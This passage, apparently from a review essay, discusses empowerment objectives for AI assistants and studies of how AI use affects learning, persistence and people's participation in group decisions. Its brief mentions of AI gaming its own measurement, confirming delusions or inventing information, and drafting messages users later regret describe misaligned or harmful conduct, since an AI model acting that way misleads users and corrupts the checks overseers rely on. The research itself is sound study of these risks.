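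Who does the work makes little difference to individual power. The robot doesn't know the person's goal, so the person has to indicate it, but pressing a labeled button is enough. The tenant with four buttons still scores as well as the one who runs her own campaign. Heitzig and Potham suggest having the robot assume that it may stop working at any moment. The two tenants would then score differently, because the robot would have a reason to prefer a tenant who can manage without it. This seems to me the proposal's most useful idea for participation, but it is an optional extra in an appendix.

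Heitzig and Potham's objective gives very little weight to people's ability to act together. They require the group total to depend only on each individual's power, and they calculate each person's power by averaging over everything the others might want. Suppose repairing a whole building takes four tenants, and each of the other three is equally likely to want any of four things. The chance that all three want the repair is 1 in 64, so the repair adds almost nothing to the first tenant's power. A tenants' association that had agreed on the repair could get it for certain. In a footnote, Heitzig and Potham say one could instead define the collective power of any group over collective goals, but they don't develop the idea. They also leave out people's ability to influence one another's power, which is most of what an organizer does.

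The evidence for all this behavior is mathematical, apart from one small experiment in the 2025 version. In all five training runs, a robot in a grid learned to fetch a key, unlock a door and step aside so that a person could get through. The experiment involved only one person and did not test anything about what that person knew.

### How a purposeful person avoids a score of zero

A tenant who always calls the inspector has zero effective empowerment because she is predictable. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) addresses this by treating the goal as uncertain.

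Goal revelation measures, in bits, how much an observer would learn about a person's goal by watching what happens. If the tenant was equally likely to want any of four outcomes, and would have acted differently for each, then seeing the new boiler arrive reveals 2 bits about what she wanted. Her actions still carry zero further information once the observer knows her goal, but she now gets credit for what she would have done if she had wanted something else. That credit depends on the observer's list of possible goals, and she scores zero if the list has only one.

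Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that goal revelation lies between the two older measures:

*minimum implied by individual power ≤ goal revelation ≤ information generated by the person's actual behavior ≤ potential empowerment*

Each step has a fairly intuitive reason. If a person usually gets what they want, the results must reveal something about their goal. The goal affects the world only through the person's actions, so the results can't reveal more about the goal than the actions put into them. Potential empowerment is a maximum over many ways of acting, and the person's actual behavior is one of them.

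Higher potential empowerment does not always let a person reach more of her goals. In one example, a person has four goals and three steps in which to act. One assistant gives her seven switches that affect nothing she cares about, and another lets her walk into any of four rooms, each of which fulfills one of her goals. The switches give her 9 bits of potential empowerment and the rooms only about 3.7, so an assistant trained to maximize potential empowerment would choose the switches, even though she can't reach any of her goals with them.

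In another example, a person uses a control panel with two buttons that works 90% of the time, and goal revelation is 0.9 bits. If someone swaps the wires, she never gets what she wants, but goal revelation is still 0.9 bits because the results identify her goal equally well.

None of these researchers applies the measures to a tenant with four options, but the calculation is simple. The table assumes that each option leads to a different goal, that delays don't matter, and that for each of the two goals she doesn't know how to reach, she would fall back on one option she knows.

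| Situation | Potential empowerment | Goal revelation | Individual power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| She knows two of the four options | 2 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| She knows all four | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| She has four correctly labeled buttons | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| She has four buttons, all wrongly labeled | 2 bits | 2 bits | None, since she never gets what she wants |

Individual power is the best of the three measures for anyone who cares about understanding, because it is the only one that falls both when a person is ignorant of her options and when she is wrong about them. However, it counts understanding only as a means. *Prediction and Empowerment* (2026) includes a proof that someone can observe a hidden fact perfectly while nothing they do has any effect, and that someone else can control many things while learning nothing about that fact. A tenant who finds out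 exactly why her landlord will never give in has gained part of the interactional component, and in Zimmerman's account she may sensibly decide to wait. But her individual power has not changed if she is no closer to any of the goals on the list.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also take the person's behavior as given and assume that everyone can see the whole state of the world. Their results apply to a real person only to the extent that the model of that person is accurate. They do not propose any of the three measures as a safe objective, and they have not trained an assistant on goal revelation.

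Simulations compared the measures in 50,000 randomly generated situations, each with eight actions and five outcomes. The order held every time. On average, potential empowerment was 0.585 bits, goal revelation was 0.497 and the guaranteed minimum was 0.274. Within sets of 50 situations, potential empowerment and goal revelation ranked the same situation highest 57.8% of the time. That is far more often than chance, but two assistants using different measures would still often make different choices. The simulations also left out useless switches and swapped wires, so agreement in real systems could be much lower.

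The paper's most practical result is a way to monitor systems that people already use. It requires knowing how often people achieve their goals and how often they would do so by chance. With four possible goals, a 90% success rate and a 25% chance rate, goal revelation must be at least 1.37 bits. Measuring the success rate requires knowing each person's goal, which an interaction log may not record. The researchers warn against training a system on this lower bound, because a system rewarded for its own measurement will corrupt it. A success rate well below chance also produces a positive bound, so anyone using the method should check whether the rate is above or below chance.

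Goal revelation, like individual power, stays at zero unless the person acts, but one press of a button can be enough to raise it. The mathematics covers only one person at a time, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe it as the base case for later work on several people with private goals. Extending it will be difficult if each person is scored separately. Suppose 101 tenants vote on whether to strike, and each is as likely to vote yes as no. If the model records only the result, that result reveals about 0.005 bits about what any one tenant wanted. Each tenant would appear to have almost no power, although together they decide whether the strike happens.

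## What using AI does to people's understanding and participation

Most tests of assistants meant to increase people's control have used simulated people, who know whatever the programmer assumes they know. Studies of real people using ordinary AI assistants can check what those people understand. As far as the public record shows, nobody trained these assistants to increase a person's control, so the studies can't show how that objective would perform. They do show that getting a task done, understanding it and doing it oneself often don't go together when AI helps.

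### Programmers learning a new library

For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) for programs that do several things at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two small tasks, such as writing a timer that counts the seconds while other functions run. A random half could use a chat assistant that could write complete solutions. Then all 52 took a quiz, without AI, on how the library works, what a piece of code does and why another piece fails.

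The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. A gap that large would rarely arise by chance (*p* = 0.01). The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be chance (*p* = 0.39). Everyone in the AI group completed both tasks, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second. The assistant therefore helped some people finish, but the AI group learned less on average.

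The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. People without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them alone, and the researchers think this is how they learned. The researchers also watched the screen recordings and found six ways people used the assistant.

| What people did with the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asked for code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
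| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for all the code and pasted it in | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with a question or two, then handed over the writing | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Asked the assistant again and again to check or fix their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the group without AI, and the other 12 averaged about 33%. The two top scorers worked like the people who pasted everything in, except that they asked questions afterward. But the groups are very small, and people chose their own way of working, so those who asked good questions might have learned the library easily anyway.

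The quiz has right answers, unlike the agree-or-disagree statements about power in the organizing research. But it covers much less than the interactional component of psychological empowerment, because using a code library doesn't involve persuading anyone. Shen and Tamkin expect a greater loss with tools that write code without waiting for a question, since composing a question takes some thought. The 2025 coding assistant is such a tool, but its user study had no quiz.

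### An assistant that holds back the answer

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested whether the design of an AI assistant affects learning. Nearly a thousand students in about 50 classes at a Turkish high school had four 90-minute math sessions in fall 2023. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students worked on practice problems, and then they took an exam without books or laptops.

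The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to practice in one of three ways. Some had only their books and notes. Others also had a plain chat assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4. The rest had a tutor version of the same assistant, told to give hints and never the full solution. Its instructions also contained the correct solution to each problem and teachers' notes on common mistakes.

The scores come from *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper. For each assistant, the table shows the average score of students without AI plus the assistant's estimated effect, out of 100.

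| What students had during practice | Practice score | Exam score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Books and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Plain assistant | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Tutor version | 64.5 | 31.7 |

The plain assistant raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. The tutor version more than doubled practice scores, and its students did about as well on the exam as students with books. The trial shows that the choice of assistant caused the difference, but not whether the hints or the teachers' notes mattered more, because the tutor version differed in several ways at once.

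The most common message to the plain assistant was "What is the answer?", and it answered correctly only about half the time. Students did not do especially badly on the exam problems that matched the practice problems it got wrong, as they should have if its reasoning errors had misled them. The researchers concluded that students had mostly copied its answers. Newer models would get far more of these problems right, which would raise the practice scores, but copying a correct answer may teach a student no more than copying a wrong one.

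Students misjudged how using AI had affected their learning. Those with the plain assistant did not think they had learned less, and those with the tutor version thought they had done better on the exam. A questionnaire about their confidence would not have detected the loss. The programmers were more aware of the effect, since the AI group rated its own learning lower than the other group did.

### Giving up sooner

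Understanding doesn't help people much if they stop trying. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomized experiments with 1,222 people, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension. In the fraction experiments, one group could ask an assistant that already had the solution to every problem. After 11 or 12 problems, the researchers removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems. People could skip any problem, and there was no penalty for wrong answers, so skipping was a fair sign that they didn't want to try.

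In the first experiment, people who had lost the assistant solved 57% of the last three problems and skipped 20%. People who never had it solved 74% and skipped 11%. But the researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, along with a few who failed an attention check. This removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it, because the assistant could help a weak student solve at least three.

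The second experiment fixed this by giving everyone a short test beforehand and excluding people based on their results. The gap in solving narrowed (71% against 77%) but was still statistically significant. The gap in skipping also narrowed (10% against 7%) and could be due to chance. These are better estimates than those from the first experiment.

In that second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the last problems and skipped 13%, while people who had asked for hints solved 76% and skipped 5%. Asking for answers may not have caused the difference, even though the two groups had done about equally well beforehand. People who had the assistant but said they never used it did best of all, solving 89%, which suggests that more motivated people made different choices from the start.

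People may also skip problems because they are annoyed at losing a tool that gave instant answers, and they may be willing to try the next day. An experiment that ends a few minutes after the assistant is removed can't distinguish that annoyance from a lasting loss of persistence.

### When AI users learned more

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, got the opposite result with 211 American undergraduates. Students had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture, and write an essay on it. A randomly chosen group could use any AI tool, and the rest could use none. Everyone then took a test without AI.

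Students in the AI group scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the other group, which averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 5.1 points ahead. The AI group includes everyone who was free to use AI, although only 68% did. Some students broke the rules on the first test, but the researchers estimate that this explains at most a modest share of the gain.

The trials probably disagree in large part because AI took over different activities. The undergraduates with AI spent 12% less time writing and 10% more time reading and searching, and the test covered what they had read. The programmers and math students could have AI do the same kind of work they were later tested on. If this is right, an assistant's effect on understanding depends largely on whether it does the parts of the work that a person needs to practice.

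As with the programmers, the effects depended on how students used AI. Contractor and Reyes classed about half of the AI users as working with it, mainly by asking for explanations, and about a third as having it do the work. The first group still had their test gains a week later, but the second group wrote better essays only while they had AI.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial in which 968 participants practiced empathic communication themselves while an AI judged and guided them. They improved by about one standard deviation on most measures. The paper also notes that nearly all trials in this area randomize which assistant people get, but not how hard people think while using it. The common explanation that mental effort makes the difference is therefore plausible but unproven.

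Trials this short can't show what years of use would do. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming site, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice records showed a stronger sign of AI use improved more slowly, except those on the rosters of two selective competitions, the ICPC and the IOI. People may turn to AI because they are already stuck, so these records can't show that AI slowed anyone down.

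### Feeling in control

Research on computer interfaces has its own version of the intrapersonal component, called the sense of agency. *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates* (2026), a study of a creative assistant, defines it as "the feeling of being in control of one's own actions, and their outcomes." Users answered a questionnaire on whether each feature increased, preserved or reduced that feeling. The questionnaire doesn't measure whether they could have produced the work themselves. It also covers a single session with a single tool, so the belief it measures is much narrower than perceived control over a workplace or a city.

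Success doesn't always make people feel more in control. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (2026) reports an earlier experiment that varied how much a computer helped people. A little help supported their sense of agency, but a lot of help lowered it, even when it helped them reach their goals. The Lunar Lander players, by contrast, seemed to feel more in control with their copilot, if anything. Perhaps people mind losing control less when the help seems to steady them than when it seems to do the job for them.

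### What people hand over in conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analyzed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, between December 12 and 19, 2025. Unlike in laboratory experiments, people chose their own tasks. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. The researchers call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest.

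| What goes wrong | In the forest example | What counts as severe in a conversation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Beliefs about reality | The person comes to think the forest is degraded scrubland | The AI confirms a delusion or invents information |
| Value judgments | The person unconsciously gives in to pressure to put the economy first | The user systematically leaves moral judgment to the AI |
| Actions | The AI drafts a public comment that misstates the person's position | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life |

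Unlike Zimmerman's, this definition explicitly requires accurate beliefs. It has no counterpart to his intrapersonal component, so a person who feels helpless but sees clearly and acts on their values does not count as disempowered. Losing a skill is disempowering only if the person needs it to see accurately or to act on their values, so the programmers' lower quiz scores would not count by themselves.

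A transcript rarely reveals a person's values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. Claude models screened and rated the conversations. Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for distorted judgments or actions was rarer, but each appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations.

About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of any kind. The share was about 5% for health and for society and culture, and below 1% for software development, the subject of about 40% of all conversations. In the typical conversation behind the figure on actions, someone asked what to say to a partner or an employer, got a complete script, and apparently sent it as written. Some people came back to say that they regretted the message, with comments such as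 "it wasn't me."

The researchers found signs that someone had adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations, and that someone had taken an action they didn't stand behind in 0.018%. They regard these rates as lower bounds, since people who regret a message may never return to mention it. But the rates could also be too high. When only one conversation in 1,300 is rated severe, most of those ratings would be errors if the model wrongly flagged one ordinary conversation in 2,000. The model's ratings were within one step of human raters' on a four-step scale over 95% of the time, but this measure counts "moderate" and "severe" as agreement.

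Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 interactions from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average, whether the potential concerned users' beliefs, judgments or actions. The share was much smaller when users showed signs of having acted against their values. It was still above average when users had adopted false beliefs, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false.

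Developers have trained assistants on ratings like these, which are a poor guide to whether AI leaves people better informed. The researchers also tested one of Anthropic's models for scoring responses on 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies. Selecting replies by its scores barely changed the share that were disempowering. The users who rate conversations may be unusual, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different reply. The study also examines each conversation separately, so it can't show whether someone who asks for scripts later writes their own messages.

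### Sending an agent to the meeting

Some researchers now propose that AI agents take part in group decisions on people's behalf. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) had 746 Americans help divide budgets among competing AI safety priorities, such as limits on government surveillance and ownership of personal data. Each person tried three methods in random order. In one, they joined a discussion with four AI agents playing other people. In another, an agent interviewed them and then spoke for them. In the third, a single AI interviewed them and wrote the budget alone.

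People preferred speaking for themselves (7.6 out of 10) to having an agent speak for them (6.9), and preferred both to the single AI (6.1). They rated the discussions about equally fair whether they or their agent took part. Their preferred budgets shifted by 15.4 percentage points on average when they took part and by 13.9 when the agent did. The difference is small, and a larger shift doesn't necessarily mean people were better informed, but it fits the idea that people reconsider more when they have to argue.

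The researchers report that agents closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and direct discussion. That figure matches the result from one of their questionnaires, but on the ten-point ratings, agents closed only about half of the gap.

A high fairness rating isn't evidence of influence, as High School in the Community showed. The researchers also acknowledge that their budget task makes changes in the group's decision hard to detect. Their evidence on influence comes from 5,947 discussions in which agents represented simulated people. Agents told to write at length, cooperate less or state preferences in numbers pulled the final budget closer to their person's wishes. In a town that made decisions this way, knowing how to instruct an agent would become part of knowing how the setting works, and residents who lacked that knowledge would lose influence without noticing.

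*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website of the same name where people can be absent from discussions altogether. Each user's agent interviews them, keeps notes on their views, and can then join discussions that the user may not know about. The agents write opinions and rank possible group statements. Users can correct or withdraw anything their agent wrote, and a weekly email points them to one of its recent actions.

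Agents' opinions within a discussion were more alike when the agents worked from their notes alone than when they had interviewed users on the topic (0.745 against 0.649 on a measure where 1 means identical). In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written from notes alone began with the same phrase. Longer notes did not make the opinions more distinctive. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and people who complete an interview may have more distinctive views to begin with. Still, the most likely explanation is that the language model supplied much of the opinion when the notes lacked relevant information.

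Counting contributions would make an absent Habermolt user look like an active participant, even though the user only gives an interview and perhaps makes a correction. Participants in Anthis and colleagues' study at least saw a discussion, but even those who spoke for themselves were talking only to AI agents. Neither study shows what happens when neighbors send agents to settle something among themselves.

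None of the studies found so far tracked whether AI users later attended more or fewer meetings, joined a group or spoke at a hearing, and none measured sociopolitical control before and after people began using AI. The skipped fraction problems are the nearest evidence on whether AI makes people less willing to try, but solving fractions alone for about three dollars is very different from taking part in a tenants' association.
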